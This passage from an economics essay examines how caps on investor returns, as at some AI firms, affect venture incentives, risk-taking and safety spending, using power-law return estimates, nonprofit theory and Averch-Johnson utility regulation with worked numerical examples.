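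Other estimates are lower. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* uses a density exponent of 2.05, which its authors chose to match several published datasets and their firm's data. Reaction Wheel lists estimates from 1.68 to 2.27. Some were calculated from summary charts and have a likely error of 0.1 to 0.2. Most of the listed estimates are below 2, which would make the average return infinite if the pattern held for returns of any size.

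| Estimate | Density exponent | Tail exponent | Share above the cap when C/k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othman, AngelList winners | 2.3 | 1.3 | 19% |
| Horsley Bridge, implied by its record | 2.2 | 1.2 | 33% |
| *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* | 2.05 | 1.05 | 76% |
| Reaction Wheel, range | 1.68 to 2.27 | 0.68 to 1.27 | 23% to everything |

The main result of *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) was also an infinite average return, and the paper concluded that seed investors should invest in every "credible" deal. With an infinite average, the average return keeps rising as investors add companies, because a larger portfolio is more likely to include a gigantic winner. But Koh and Othman explain that this result came from a theoretical model fitted to AngelList data, not from measuring returns directly. A direct fit to AngelList data, published six months later, gave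 a finite average.

Koh and Othman found that among 10,665 AngelList investors, average yearly returns rose by about 0.07 percentage points for each additional company in a portfolio, as expected if returns have an infinite average. They acknowledge that better investors may make more investments, which would produce the same pattern.

Even in the model, the infinite average appears only after a startup has existed for a little over five years, Othman says in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019). *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) adds that it does not hold for startups below a certain quality.

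Measured tails probably look too thin. Most samples contain none of the rarest and largest returns, so estimated exponents tend to be too high, as *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) argues. The paper recommends changing payoffs to cut off exposure to extreme outcomes, so that the exact exponent no longer matters. A return cap limits this exposure for investors. With k equal to the stake and a cap of 100 times the stake, lowering the tail exponent from 1.5 to 1.05 raises the expected payment to investors from 2.8 to 5.1 times the stake. The residual claimant's expected payment rises about 80-fold, from 0.2 to 15.9 times the stake. Investors can therefore price a capped stake much more confidently than the residual claimant can value the returns above the cap.

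The share of value above a cap also depends on how large returns can get in practice. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* mentions a return of about 400 times the stake on the design company Figma and an estimated 20,000 times on the first angel investment in Google. Under the paper's power law, which starts at 0.35 times the stake, over 70% of value lies above 100 times the stake if returns have no limit. That share falls to nearly 40% if the maximum return is 20,000 times the stake, and to a little over a fifth if it is 1,000 times.

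The paper also simulated funds in which no investment could return more than a set multiple, from 50 to 1,000. These limits represented the most that companies can achieve, but a contractual cap on every investment would have the same effect on a fund's returns. The limits changed a fund's chance of a large gain but not its risk of losing money. With a limit of 50 times, adding investments beyond about 40 lowered the chance of doubling the fund's money, because no single winner could make up for so many failures.

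Even a very successful AI investment can end up worth well under 100 times the amount invested. The venture firm Sound Ventures invested about $435 million in Anthropic, and its stake grew to roughly $7 billion (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*). That is about 16 times the investment, although people who bought shares earlier at lower prices could have made much more.

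### Is money worth less in the outcomes above the cap?

The power-law calculations count every dollar equally, but most people get less from an extra dollar when they are already rich. Daniel Bernoulli used this idea in 1738 to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game. The largest returns from an AI firm should be discounted further, because the firm might return thousands of times the investment only if its technology had transformed the economy and made nearly everyone rich, and investors might then have little use for the money they gave up.

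The power-law formula can include this effect. Suppose a dollar's value is proportional to X^(−b), where X is the firm's return. The share of value above the cap then follows the same formula, with a + b in place of a. If a dollar loses half its value with each tenfold rise in the firm's return, b is about 0.3. This raises a tail exponent of 1.2 to an effective 1.5 and reduces the share above 100 times k from 33% to 6.7%. So even a modest decline in the value of extra dollars can matter as much as the disagreement between studies of venture returns.

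Black-Scholes prices need no such adjustment if the market price of the shares already reflects how much investors value money in each outcome. Discounting them again would count the effect twice.

Even with general abundance, money would still matter for getting things that stay scarce, such as land in a particular place, political influence and control of companies. People compete for these with their relative wealth, and if total wealth rises tenfold, a payment of $100 million is one-tenth as large a share of it as before. An investor who wants influence would then care more about a cap fixed in dollars, because the residual claimant would receive the money above the cap, which could still buy influence.

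Investors also compare themselves with one another. In the Kauffman Fellows interview, Othman says that investors who miss a seed investment that returns 5,000 times the money are publicly embarrassed and jealous of those who took part. His account doesn't measure how investors value money, but people who feel this way would not stop caring about returns once they were financially comfortable.

A firm's success could also leave many people no richer. Cameron cites estimates that Anthropic's debut made nearly all of its roughly 5,300 employees millionaires on paper, and most other people gained nothing. If AI replaced an investor's other income, money from an AI stake would be worth more to them because they would need it more.

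The right discount for returns above a cap depends partly on the firm's size when the investor buys in. A startup worth $10 million can grow 100-fold and still be worth only $1 billion, which would not noticeably change anyone else's wealth. Shares bought at Anthropic's first-day closing valuation could return 100 times their purchase price only if the company reached a value of $127 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

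## Which decisions can a cap change even if it is never reached?

In the earlier example, a cap of $20 million on a $1 million stake led an investor to choose a modest project whose returns could never reach the cap. A much higher cap can have the same effect when the chance of success is smaller and the payoff is larger.

Suppose a firm can pursue one of two projects, with all returns in present value. Project A has a 50% chance of returning 10 times the investment, and project B has a 1% chance of returning 2,000 times. Each returns nothing if it fails. Without a cap, A has an expected return of 0.50 × 10 = 5 times the investment and B has one of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 times, so an investor who maximizes expected return chooses B.

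Under a 100-times cap, B's expected return to the investor is 1 times the stake (0.01 × 100), while A's is still 5. The investor therefore chooses A, which can return at most a tenth of the cap, and the expected value of the firm's work falls from 20 times the stake to 5.

B overtakes A when the cap is 5 / 0.01 = 500 times the stake. More generally, if the safer option is worth v and the ambitious one has a chance p of passing the cap, investors switch to the ambitious one at a cap of v / p. If A returned 3 times the stake instead of 10, it would be worth 1.5, and the cap would stop affecting the choice at 150. If only one option were available, investors would fund it under any cap at or above its break-even multiple, which is 100 for B and 2 for A.

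The level at which a cap stops affecting decisions therefore varies from one decision to another, even within one firm. An investor who strongly dislikes risk might choose A even without a cap, in which case the cap would not affect this decision at any level.

### Effort

How much a cap weakens the incentive to work for a better result depends on what the work would achieve. Suppose extra research would double project B's chance of success from 1% to 2%. Without a cap, this is worth 20 times the stake to investors. Under a 100-times cap, it is worth only as much as the stake. Raising project A's chance of success is worth the same with or without the cap.

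Other work, such as cutting costs, improves every outcome a little. In outcomes that would pass the cap anyway, investors still collect the full cap but gain nothing from the improvement. The cap therefore reduces the incentive to do this work by a larger share than it reduces the value of the investment. If returns follow a power law with tail exponent *a*, the share of incentive lost is exactly *a* times the share of value lost. With an exponent of 1.5, a cap at 100 times the minimum return removes 6.7% of the value and 10% of the incentive. With an exponent of 1.2, it removes 33% of the value and 40% of the incentive. If a firm is certain to pass the cap, investors gain nothing from a small improvement.

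### Risk

Investors become more cautious as their returns approach the cap, because they would still bear the losses from a gamble but would keep little of the gains. Suppose a firm can take a gamble that is equally likely to double its value or cut it to a quarter, which raises the value by 12.5% on average. If the investors' stake is worth 8 times what they paid, a cap of 100 times makes no difference, and they accept. If it is worth 80 times, the gamble would leave them with either 100 or 20 times what they paid, an average of 60, so they refuse.

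In this example, the caution starts when the stake is worth about 57 times the original investment and lasts until it would be worth 400 times without the cap. Beyond that, investors would collect the full 100 times their investment even if the gamble failed, so they no longer care whether the firm takes it.

*Allocating voting rights under risk-shifting incentives* (Fioriti, Hernández-Chanto and Ordoñez-Calafí, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of debt. Debt is also a capped claim, because lenders receive no more than the firm owes them. In the model, lenders and shareholders vote on a risky policy. When the amount owed is close to what the firm would be worth without the policy, every lender votes against it and every shareholder votes for it, regardless of how good or bad it is.

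### Growth and reinvestment

Investors also want their money sooner as they approach a fixed-multiple cap. Suppose a stake is worth 60 times the original investment and grows by 30% a year, while the investor's cost of capital is 15%. Without a cap, the investor gains by staying in for as long as that growth continues. Under a 100-times cap, the best time to cash out is in two years, when the stake reaches the cap. That payment has a present value of 75.6 times the original investment, compared with 65.8 times if the investor cashes out after three years.

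If the stake were worth only 6 times the original investment, it would take almost 11 years to reach the cap, and the investor would happily let the firm reinvest its profits. The effect is therefore weak in a young firm and strong in one near the cap, unless the cap grows fast enough.

### Price

A cap can raise or lower prices. Suppose a firm must set its price before it knows how strong demand will be. A low price would return 40 times the stake if demand is weak and 100 times if it is strong. A high price would return 20 times or 180 times. If both levels of demand are equally likely, the high price returns 100 times the stake on average and the low price returns 70. A 100-times cap reduces the high price's average return to 60, so investors prefer the low price. With a cap above 120 times, they would prefer the high price again.

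But some firms charge low prices at first, accepting years of losses for a small chance of dominating a market later. A cap reduces the value of that chance, so it gives them a reason to charge more now. In both cases, investors favour the price that does better in modest outcomes. A cap has no effect on the choice if no price the firm is considering could take returns past it.

### Quality and safety

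Weaker profit incentives can benefit customers, and sometimes even the owner. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, ask why a selfish founder would choose nonprofit status, which bars the people who control a firm from taking its profits. Their explanation applies when buyers can't enforce quality in court. For example, parents who pay a nursery in advance may worry that it will then hire cheaper, less competent staff.

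In their model, the founder is paid before deciding how good to make the product. Cutting quality saves money but hurts the founder personally, for example through a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience. A for-profit founder keeps all the savings as cash, while a nonprofit founder can spend them only on perks, such as better offices or longer holidays, which are worth less to the founder than cash.

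For example, suppose a good version of the product costs $2 to make, a poor version costs $0.50, and delivering the poor one has a personal cost of $1. A for-profit owner cheats because the $1.50 saved is more than the $1 personal cost. If a nonprofit's founder values a dollar of perks at $0.50, the saving is worth only $0.75 to them, so they deliver the good version.

Buyers anticipate this and pay the nonprofit more. If they value the good version at $10, the nonprofit makes $8, which is worth $4 to its founder. A for-profit owner would get $8.50 minus the amount by which buyers mark down the poor version. A selfish founder therefore chooses nonprofit status if the markdown is more than $4.50. If the good version were worth $20, the markdown would have to be more than $9.50, because the founder gives up more when profits are high. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore predict that very profitable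 firms will rarely be nonprofits.

The promise works only if the founder can't convert the firm after collecting the money. Some US nonprofits do convert, especially hospitals, but the law restricts what happens to their profits. Weak incentives also have a drawback. Warren points out in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* that someone with less reason to cut quality also has less reason to cut waste.

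The evidence for better quality is mixed. Glaeser and Shleifer cite a finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way of keeping patients calm, but acknowledge that some comparisons of hospitals found little difference. They respond that quality a court can't verify may also be hard for researchers to measure. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute. *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014) offers a rival explanation, that a selfish founder may choose nonprofit status because nonprofits face shorter sanctions when they disappoint people, which can make them more rewarding in the long run.

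A very high return cap protects quality much less than nonprofit status does, because investors keep every dollar up to the cap. In the example, cheating is no longer profitable when the owner expects to keep less than two-thirds of the savings. If the savings are the same in every outcome, this requires more than a one-third chance that the firm passes the cap. Few ventures have that high a chance of returning 100 times the investment.

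The cap matters more for shortcuts that pay off mainly in a huge success. Suppose skipping safety tests would raise project B's chance of success from 1% to 1.5% but add expected legal costs of 0.8 times the stake. Without a cap, the shortcut raises investors' expected payout by 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 times the stake, so they take it. Under a 100-times cap, it raises their expected payout by only 0.5 times the stake, which is less than the legal costs, so they refuse. They would take it under any cap above 160 times the stake.

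The same arithmetic can discourage safety when a precaution makes a huge success more likely. Suppose a precaution cost 0.8 times the stake and raised the chance of success by the same half a percentage point, perhaps by preventing an accident that would ruin the firm. Uncapped investors would pay for it and capped investors would not. A cap makes investors more careful when a precaution lowers the chance of a huge success instead.

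### When to build, and how much

Many investments are hard to reverse, so firms can gain by waiting for more information. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observes that firms usually wait to invest until prices are well above long-run average cost. He explains this by comparing an investment opportunity to a financial option. Economists have used this approach to study price ceilings.

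Suppose a plant costs $100 million, starts earning at once and lasts forever, and investors need 10% a year. It would earn $16 million this year. From next year, it is equally likely to keep earning $16 million a year or to earn only $8 million. Building now is worth 16 + 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 80 − 100 = $36 million. Waiting a year and building only if income stays high is worth 0.5 × (160 − 90.9) = $34.5 million today, so the firm builds now.

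If a price ceiling limits income to $12 million a year, the value of building now falls to $12 million and the value of waiting falls to $14.5 million. Building now loses more value because the ceiling also reduces this year's income. The firm therefore waits, even though building now would still be profitable.

Without the ceiling, the firm builds now if this year's income is at least $14.5 million. The size of later income in the good outcome doesn't affect this threshold, because a firm that waits can still build and collect it. A ceiling above $14.5 million therefore has no effect on when the firm builds. With a ceiling of $12 million, the firm builds now only if the chance of a fall in income is below 27%, and with a ceiling of $10 million, only if the chance is below 8%. As the ceiling approaches $9.1 million, which just covers the cost of capital, the firm builds now only if it is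 nearly certain that income won't fall.

Dixit (1991), in *Irreversible Investment with Price Ceilings*, shows the same effect in a competitive industry. Without a ceiling, new investment keeps the price from rising above a certain level. If the government sets a ceiling below that level, firms wait to invest until demand would support an even higher price, which they aren't allowed to charge. As the ceiling falls to long-run average cost, this "shadow" price rises to infinity and investment stops. Because firms build less, a tighter ceiling generally raises the long-run average price.

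Dobbs's *Intertemporal Price Cap Regulation under Uncertainty* shows that a monopolist can respond differently. In its main example, a unit of capacity costs £100. Competing firms would charge £15 for its output if they knew future demand. If they didn't, they would add capacity once the price reached £18.24. The table shows how much a monopolist builds at the start under different price ceilings, compared with a competitive industry facing the same uncertainty.

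| Price ceiling | Price customers would pay for the capacity built | Capacity compared with a competitive industry |
|---|---|---|
| £15.01 | £65.00 | 7.8% |
| £15.50 | £29.10 | 39.4% |
| £18.24 | £23.60 | 59.6% |
| £25.00 | £27.20 | 45.1% |
| £30.00 | £31.10 | 34.5% |
| £36.49 or more | £36.49 | 25.0% |

The ceiling stops mattering at £36.49, the price at which the monopolist would expand without one. A ceiling just below that makes the monopolist build more, because holding back capacity no longer raises the price as much. Only a ceiling very close to £15 makes it build less. *Price Cap Regulation and Investment Incentives under Demand Uncertainty* finds the same two effects in an industry with a few large firms, where a ceiling makes waiting more valuable but reduces the gain from keeping capacity scarce.

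A return cap is less likely than a price ceiling to increase investment in this way. A firm under a price ceiling can still earn more by selling more, but once returns reach a return cap, investors gain nothing from higher prices or sales.

Models differ on whether a limit affects investment before the firm reaches it. *Investment, uncertainty, and price stabilization schemes* (Smith, 1994) finds that firms slow their investment as the price approaches a ceiling, because they expect the price to fall back. But *Profit sharing and investment by regulated utilities* (Moretto, Panteghini and Scarpa, 2007) finds no such effect in a scheme closer to a return cap, where the regulator tightens a utility's price controls once its profit passes a threshold. Until profit reaches the threshold, the utility invests and expands exactly when it would have without one. Expansion then stops until profit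 rises to a distinctly higher level. If the utility has already built everything worth building when profit reaches the threshold, the threshold never affects investment.

Research on taxes is similarly divided. Panteghini (2005), in *Asymmetric Taxation under Incremental and Sequential Investment*, finds that a tax on returns above a threshold leaves investment unchanged even if the government refunds nothing when returns are low. Yet *Risky business*, a study of policy uncertainty, cites evidence that fewer people became entrepreneurs in US states where tax rates rose more steeply with income. Both could be right, because a firm that can wait decides whether to build now based mainly on current income and what could go wrong, while someone choosing between a salary and a startup also cares about how much they would keep if it went well. A very high return cap should therefore have more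 effect on which ventures people start than on when an existing firm expands.

### What if the residual claimant controls the firm?

These effects on investors may not matter if someone else makes the decisions. In the earlier example, a foundation that picked the project and received everything above the cap made the same choice as an uncapped investor. With projects A and B and a 100-times cap, it would expect nothing from A and 0.01 × (2,000 − 100) = 19 times the stake from B, so it would pick B if it wanted the money. The cap would change who gets the profit without weakening the firm's incentive to earn it.

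Tax theory supports this argument, as do ordinary companies. According to a note from IESE, a business school, a tax on profit doesn't change the most profitable level of investment if it reduces revenues and deductible costs by the same proportion. The owner keeps a smaller share of the profit but still wants the profit to be as large as possible. In ordinary companies, lenders have capped claims, but the companies still pursue profit because shareholders, who receive what is left, are in control.

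The argument depends on the residual claimant wanting more money, and a nonprofit may not. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a nonprofit that receives more donations cares less about extra revenue and more about quality, because each additional dollar of perquisites is worth less. They also cite a study of nonprofit hospitals in California, which saved government windfalls instead of spending them. A foundation with urgent uses for money might want profit as much as any shareholder, but one that already had more than it could use well might not.

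A residual claimant who does want the money may take too much risk. Suppose returns are capped at 100 times the investors' stake and the foundation receives everything above that. The firm is worth 80 times the stake, and the foundation can take a gamble with a 10% chance of raising that to 400 times and a 90% chance of reducing it to 20. The gamble lowers the firm's expected value from 80 to 58. But the foundation receives nothing at 80 and expects 0.10 × 300 = 30 from the gamble, so it gambles. Investors who foresee this will want some control over the firm. Fioriti and colleagues show that dividing the votes between the two groups can lead to good decisions when one group has most of the claim on the firm's money. When the claims are more evenly balanced, there may be no division of votes that works.

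Managers with capped pay can also weaken the foundation's control, so an uncapped owner isn't enough to preserve the drive for profit. OpenAI, whose caps applied to employees too, paid staff in "profit participation units" instead of ordinary shares, according to Sherwood News. Managers with capped stakes would prefer project A, and even if the foundation told them to pursue B, they could give A the best staff. The foundation could fix this by giving managers some of the money above the cap. A manager who gets 1% of the investors' capped returns would prefer B if they also got more than 0.21% of the excess.

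Investors can also influence decisions without running the firm. Dewatripont and Tirole (1994), in *A Theory of Debt and Equity*, argue that the payments investors stand to receive determine when they want to intervene in management. Lenders often have the power to intervene. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor control rights and firm investment policy*, found that 32% of the agreements they studied between banks and public companies explicitly restricted the company's capital spending.

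When a borrower breaks a financial condition of its loan, its lenders can demand immediate repayment, but they usually waive that right in exchange for tighter terms. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) examines these breaches at US public companies from 1996 to 2008. The companies' assets grew by 10% in the year before a breach and shrank by 6% in the year after it. Capital spending and acquisitions fell, and the chance that a company would force out its chief executive in a given quarter rose from about 1.5% to about 4%.

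The companies were already performing worse before the breach, so some would have cut back anyway. But the changes came suddenly after it and remained when the researchers controlled for performance. The caution didn't harm shareholders on average. Cash flow recovered, and the shares returned about 5% a year more than expected for their risk. These lenders had little to gain from growth, since the most they could receive was full repayment. Investors with a veto in a firm worth 5 times their stake, under a 100-times cap, would still gain from almost any growth, so they would have much less reason to block it.

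## What do utilities do when their return is capped near the cost of capital?

A utility's owners usually earn close to their maximum return, because a regulator sets the company's prices with a particular return in mind, whereas most investors under a 100-times cap will never get near that limit. Economists have studied the tight caps on utilities since the early 1960s, and their main worry is that utilities will buy too much equipment.

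### How a regulator sets prices

In the United States, state commissions set most utility prices at a hearing called a rate case. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, describes two steps. The commission first works out how much revenue the utility needs in total, then decides how much each group of customers will pay. The first step uses a simple sum:

Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes and fees + (allowed return × capital base)

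The capital base is what the utility paid for its power plants, wires and pipes, minus the depreciation it has already charged to customers. Suppose a utility has a capital base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8%, or $800 million a year. If it also has $1.2 billion of operating costs, $400 million of depreciation and $200 million of taxes, it needs $2.6 billion in annual revenue. If it sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, its average price is 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

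The commission can refuse to count spending it considers unreasonable, such as baseball tickets for the chief executive's family. Under US law, prices must give the utility a fair chance to recover what it efficiently invested, but no more.

If the allowed return equals the cost of capital, investors break even. Suppose a utility buys a $100 machine that lasts two years, and both rates are 10%. In the first year, customers pay $50 for depreciation and a $10 return. In the second, they pay another $50 for depreciation and a $5 return on the remaining $50. Discounted at 10%, the payments of $60 and $55 are worth $100 today. If the allowed return were 12%, the payments would be worth $102.64, so investors would gain $2.64 as soon as the utility bought the machine.

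If investors expect a utility to earn more than its cost of capital, its share price will value it at more than its capital base. Joskow reports that US electric utilities have been worth more than their capital base in most periods.

Regulators can look up what a utility pays on its debts, but they have to estimate the return its shareholders need. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) found that commissions approved almost exactly the cost of debt that utilities requested, but cut the requested return on equity by about a percentage point. The paper estimates that even after that cut, the approved returns of the past three decades were one to five percentage points above what shareholders needed.

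### Why a capped monopolist buys too much capital

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, asked how a profit-seeking monopolist would respond to a limit on its rate of return, and applied the answer to US telephone and telegraph companies. Their firm uses capital K, which costs r a year per dollar, and labour L, which costs a wage w. If its revenue is R, its profit is R − wL − rK. The regulator requires that what is left after wages be no more than a fraction s of the firm's capital:

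(R − wL) / K ≤ s

Multiplying by K and subtracting the cost of capital gives:

Profit ≤ (s − r)K

If a utility's allowed return is 12% and its cost of capital is 10%, it may keep 2 cents a year above its cost of capital for each dollar of capital it owns. A utility that could earn more than this can keep more only by owning more capital.

To find the firm's best choice, let λ be the extra profit it would make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar after wages. When the cap binds, λ is between 0 and 1. Maximizing profit subject to the cap then gives two conditions, where R_K is the revenue from the last dollar of capital and R_L is the revenue from the last unit of labour:

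R_K = r − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (s − r)

R_L = w

The second condition holds for any profit-seeking firm, which hires until the last worker brings in just enough to cover the wage. An uncapped firm would also buy capital until the last dollar brought in r. But if s is greater than r, the first condition implies that R_K is below r, so the capped firm keeps buying past that point. It therefore uses more capital and less labour than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require.

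Suppose a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%, output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, and capital costs 10% a year. The firm then spends a quarter of its revenue on wages, whatever the cap. Without a cap, it takes in $100 million a year, spends $25 million on wages, and uses $250 million of capital, which costs $25 million a year. The $75 million left after wages is a 30% return on that capital.

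| Allowed return | Capital ($ million) | Price (monopoly = 100) | Profit ($ million a year) | Cost above the cheapest method | Customers' surplus plus profit ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,126 | 61 | 11 | 13% | 176 |
| 15% | 707 | 71 | 35 | 6% | 177 |
| 20% | 459 | 82 | 46 | 2% | 168 |
| 30% or more | 250 | 100 | 50 | 0% | 150 |

Customers' surplus is the amount by which they value the product above what they pay for it.

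With an allowed return of 15%, the last dollar of capital brings in 5 cents a year but costs 10 cents. The firm buys it anyway because it lets the firm keep another 15 cents a year after wages. Of this, 5 cents is what the capital brings in, and 10 cents is income the firm would otherwise have had to give up by charging less. After paying 10 cents for the capital, the owners are 5 cents better off.

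In the example, the cap stops affecting the firm's decisions at 30%, which is three times the cost of capital and the return the firm would earn without regulation. In Averch and Johnson's proposition, as Corey (1971) quotes it, the upper limit is also the unregulated return, which depends on how much monopoly power the firm has. A company with close rivals might earn 11% without a cap, so a 12% cap would not affect it.

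Waste is greatest when the allowed return is just above the cost of capital, because the firm has to own a great deal of capital before its return falls that low. If the allowed return exactly equals the cost of capital, the firm makes no profit whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose any particular mix of inputs. *The Averch-Johnson Effect* lists among the common misunderstandings of the model the belief that a more generous allowed return increases the waste because the firm earns more on each dollar of capital.

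Customers can still gain from a tight cap. In the example, an 11% cap raises costs by 13% but cuts the price by 39%. The best cap for customers and owners together is about 12.9%, which balances lower prices against higher costs. But a regulator would need to know the firm's technology, costs and demand to find that level. As Joskow points out, a regulator who knew all that could work out the right mix of capital and labour and penalize the firm for departing from it.

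### What the extra capital buys

The firm in the model normally puts its extra capital to use, for example by automating work that people could do more cheaply. It would buy useless equipment, a practice known as gold plating, only if selling more output would reduce its revenue. In that case, useless equipment would let the firm enlarge its capital base without increasing its sales.

A capped firm may also expand into other regulated markets where it loses money. Suppose the firm with the 15% cap invests $100 million in a second market that brings in $7 million a year after wages, $3 million less than the cost of the capital. The investment lets it keep another $15 million a year across both markets. If the firm can earn the other $8 million by raising prices in its main market, its owners gain $5 million a year after the cost of the capital. Averch and Johnson warned that a regulated company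 could drive out competitors with lower costs in this way.

Some of the capital may go into better service. Besanko (1988), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety*, studied a monopolist whose customers differ in how much they value quality. Under plausible assumptions about technology, a return cap raises the quality offered to every customer, sometimes beyond what is worth its cost. Customers gain overall, and total welfare also rises if the cap is close to the return the monopolist would earn without it.

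### A simulation with more waste

In *Capital bias in the price cap and revenue cap regulation*, Kuosmanen and Nguyen (2019) simulated a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve. They varied the allowed return from 1.02, just above the cost of capital, to 10. The table shows some of their results as percentages of what an unregulated monopolist would choose.

| Regulation parameter | Output | Price | Profit | Customers' surplus | Capital relative to other inputs |
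|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 110% | 92% | 2% | 121% | 9,611% |
| 1.25 | 110% | 92% | 24% | 121% | 6,390% |
| 1.50 | 109% | 92% | 41% | 120% | 4,444% |
| 2.00 | 109% | 93% | 60% | 118% | 2,502% |
| 2.25 | 109% | 93% | 67% | 118% | 1,975% |
| 10.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 2.25, the firm still uses almost 20 times as much capital relative to other inputs as it would without a cap. At 10, the cap has no effect, so it stops binding somewhere between the two. The paper reports no results in that range.

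Kuosmanen and Nguyen conclude that fairly light regulation achieves the main benefits. This is right for customers, because a cap of 2.25 gives them 18 of the 21 percentage points they would gain from the tightest cap. But very little of the owners' lost profit reaches customers. Under the tightest cap, revenue rises by 1% while profit falls by 98%, so the firm must spend nearly all the lost profit on extra inputs.

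If unit costs don't depend on output, a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve makes twice as much profit as its customers receive in surplus. The tightest cap would then give customers about 11 cents for every 98 cents it took from the owners. Even with a cap of 2.25, customers would gain 9 cents and owners would lose 33. Every binding cap in the simulation would leave customers and owners worse off in total than no cap.

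In the earlier example, every cap in the table was better than no cap. The two results differ mainly because of demand. A firm that can win many new customers by cutting its price can use more capital productively. In the simulation, extra sales soon stop adding to revenue, so the firm enlarges its capital base mainly by substituting capital for other inputs.

### Utilities that earned less than their cap

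The model assumes that utilities earn their full allowed return and that this return is at least the cost of capital. *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return* (Rothwell and Eastman, 1986) compared allowed and actual returns in 50 US jurisdictions from 1973 to 1982. On average, electric utilities earned less than their allowed return in every year except 1973. The shortfall was about a quarter of a percentage point in 1974 and grew to 1.43 points in 1981.

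Rothwell and Eastman estimated from share prices and bond yields that even the full allowed return was below the cost of capital, by 0.76 percentage points in 1980 and 1.77 in 1981. By a second measure, based on utilities' accounts, the cost of capital was below the allowed return in every year. The market measure is more relevant to new investment because it reflects what investors could have earned elsewhere at the time.

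If the allowed return is 1.77 points below the cost of capital, a utility loses $1.77 a year on every extra $100 it invests, so it has a reason to build as little as the regulator will accept. In *Save Now, Freeze Later*, Navarro warned that commissions were distorting investment by holding rates down, and that customers would later face higher prices and less reliable service. Utilities' actual returns were below the cap in these years, but the cap could still affect their decisions because investors had little hope of earning enough on new investments.

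The shortfall also complicates early tests of the model. In *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975), Petersen used data on electricity producers' costs, input prices and output, with three measures of how strict regulators were. Lower allowed returns were associated with higher costs and a larger share of costs going to capital. This supports the model's less obvious prediction, that tighter caps cause more waste.

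But Rothwell and Eastman list Petersen's study among those that used actual returns in place of allowed ones. A utility's actual return is its income divided by its capital base, so a utility that builds too much lowers its own return even if its regulator is no stricter than others. The predicted pattern could therefore appear in a study of actual returns whether or not the cap caused it. Rothwell and Eastman conclude that the substitution biases results in favour of the model.

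McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, raised a different objection to Petersen's test and three others. Their measures of capital, such as a plant's cost or capacity, didn't show whether capital was replacing fuel. Utilities have to meet demand at every moment, so much of their capacity stands idle outside peak hours. This idle capacity may be excessive, but it doesn't save fuel. A utility replaces fuel with capital when it buys a more efficient plant, which costs more to build but burns less fuel. McKay therefore tested whether plants were too efficient given their fuel prices and output, and found no sign that they were. He thought that detecting the effect, if it was important, would take very different data.

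### Do higher allowed returns lead to more capital?

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis later assembled better data, from about 3,600 rate cases covering the major US electricity and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022. For each utility, they measured how the gap between its allowed return on equity and the ten-year government bond yield changed from one case to the next, and compared this with the change in its capital. They controlled for changes common to all utilities at the same time, such as a general fall in interest rates.

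In the 2025 version of the study, a one-point rise in the gap went with 3.4% more capital by the end of the rate case and a 2.6% larger capital base in the following one. Spending on local distribution networks increased most clearly. Total operating costs did not clearly change, which suggests that utilities were favouring capital and not simply growing. The published version, *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), puts the increase in capital at 2% to 4%, or $200 million to $400 million for a utility with $10 billion of capital.

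The study can't rule out reverse causation. A commission that wants more construction, perhaps to create jobs, might approve a higher return to pay for it. Some utilities may also have bought existing assets from other companies, which would increase their capital base without adding to the grid. The 2025 version said that a higher return "increases" capital, while the 2026 version says only that it "corresponds to" an increase.

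Customers lose more from the high returns themselves than from the extra capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate the excess cost to customers at $7 billion a year on average, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion in the 2025 version, and attribute most of it directly to the returns. If a utility with $10 billion of capital raises half of it from shareholders, one extra percentage point on their return costs customers $50 million a year, even if the utility builds nothing new.

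In the example of the Averch-Johnson model, raising the allowed return from 11% to 15% reduced the firm's capital from $1,126 million to $707 million. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities with higher allowed returns own more capital, which appears to contradict the model.

The most likely explanation is that real utilities stop adding capital for a different reason than the firm in the model does. The modeled firm stops when it can't get any more money out of its customers. Each dollar of capital lowers its average return, so it takes more capital to bring that average down to a lower allowed return. In practice, a commission raises prices to cover whatever capital it approves, and most households can't easily do without electricity. The need for approval, which takes time, lawyers and political goodwill, is what limits the utility.

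Suppose that getting another $1 billion of projects approved costs a utility the equivalent of $15 million a year. If the allowed return is one point above the cost of capital, the projects earn $10 million a year more than they cost to finance, so the utility doesn't pursue them. If it is two points above, they earn $20 million more, and the utility goes ahead. A higher allowed return then leads to more capital, as the recent data show. In the model, adding capital takes no such effort, so the firm adds as much as it can even when the allowed return is only a hundredth of a point above the cost of capital.

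In both accounts, a return above the cost of capital encourages a utility to invest more than it should, but they differ on what happens if regulators reduce that return. *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025), from the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, proposes setting the two rates equal. In the Averch-Johnson model, a regulator who aimed for equality but set the return slightly too high would cause the most waste. If approval is the real limit, the same small error would do little harm, because few projects would be worth the trouble. Setting the return too low, as in 1980 and 1981, is risky in either case because the utility then loses money on everything it builds.

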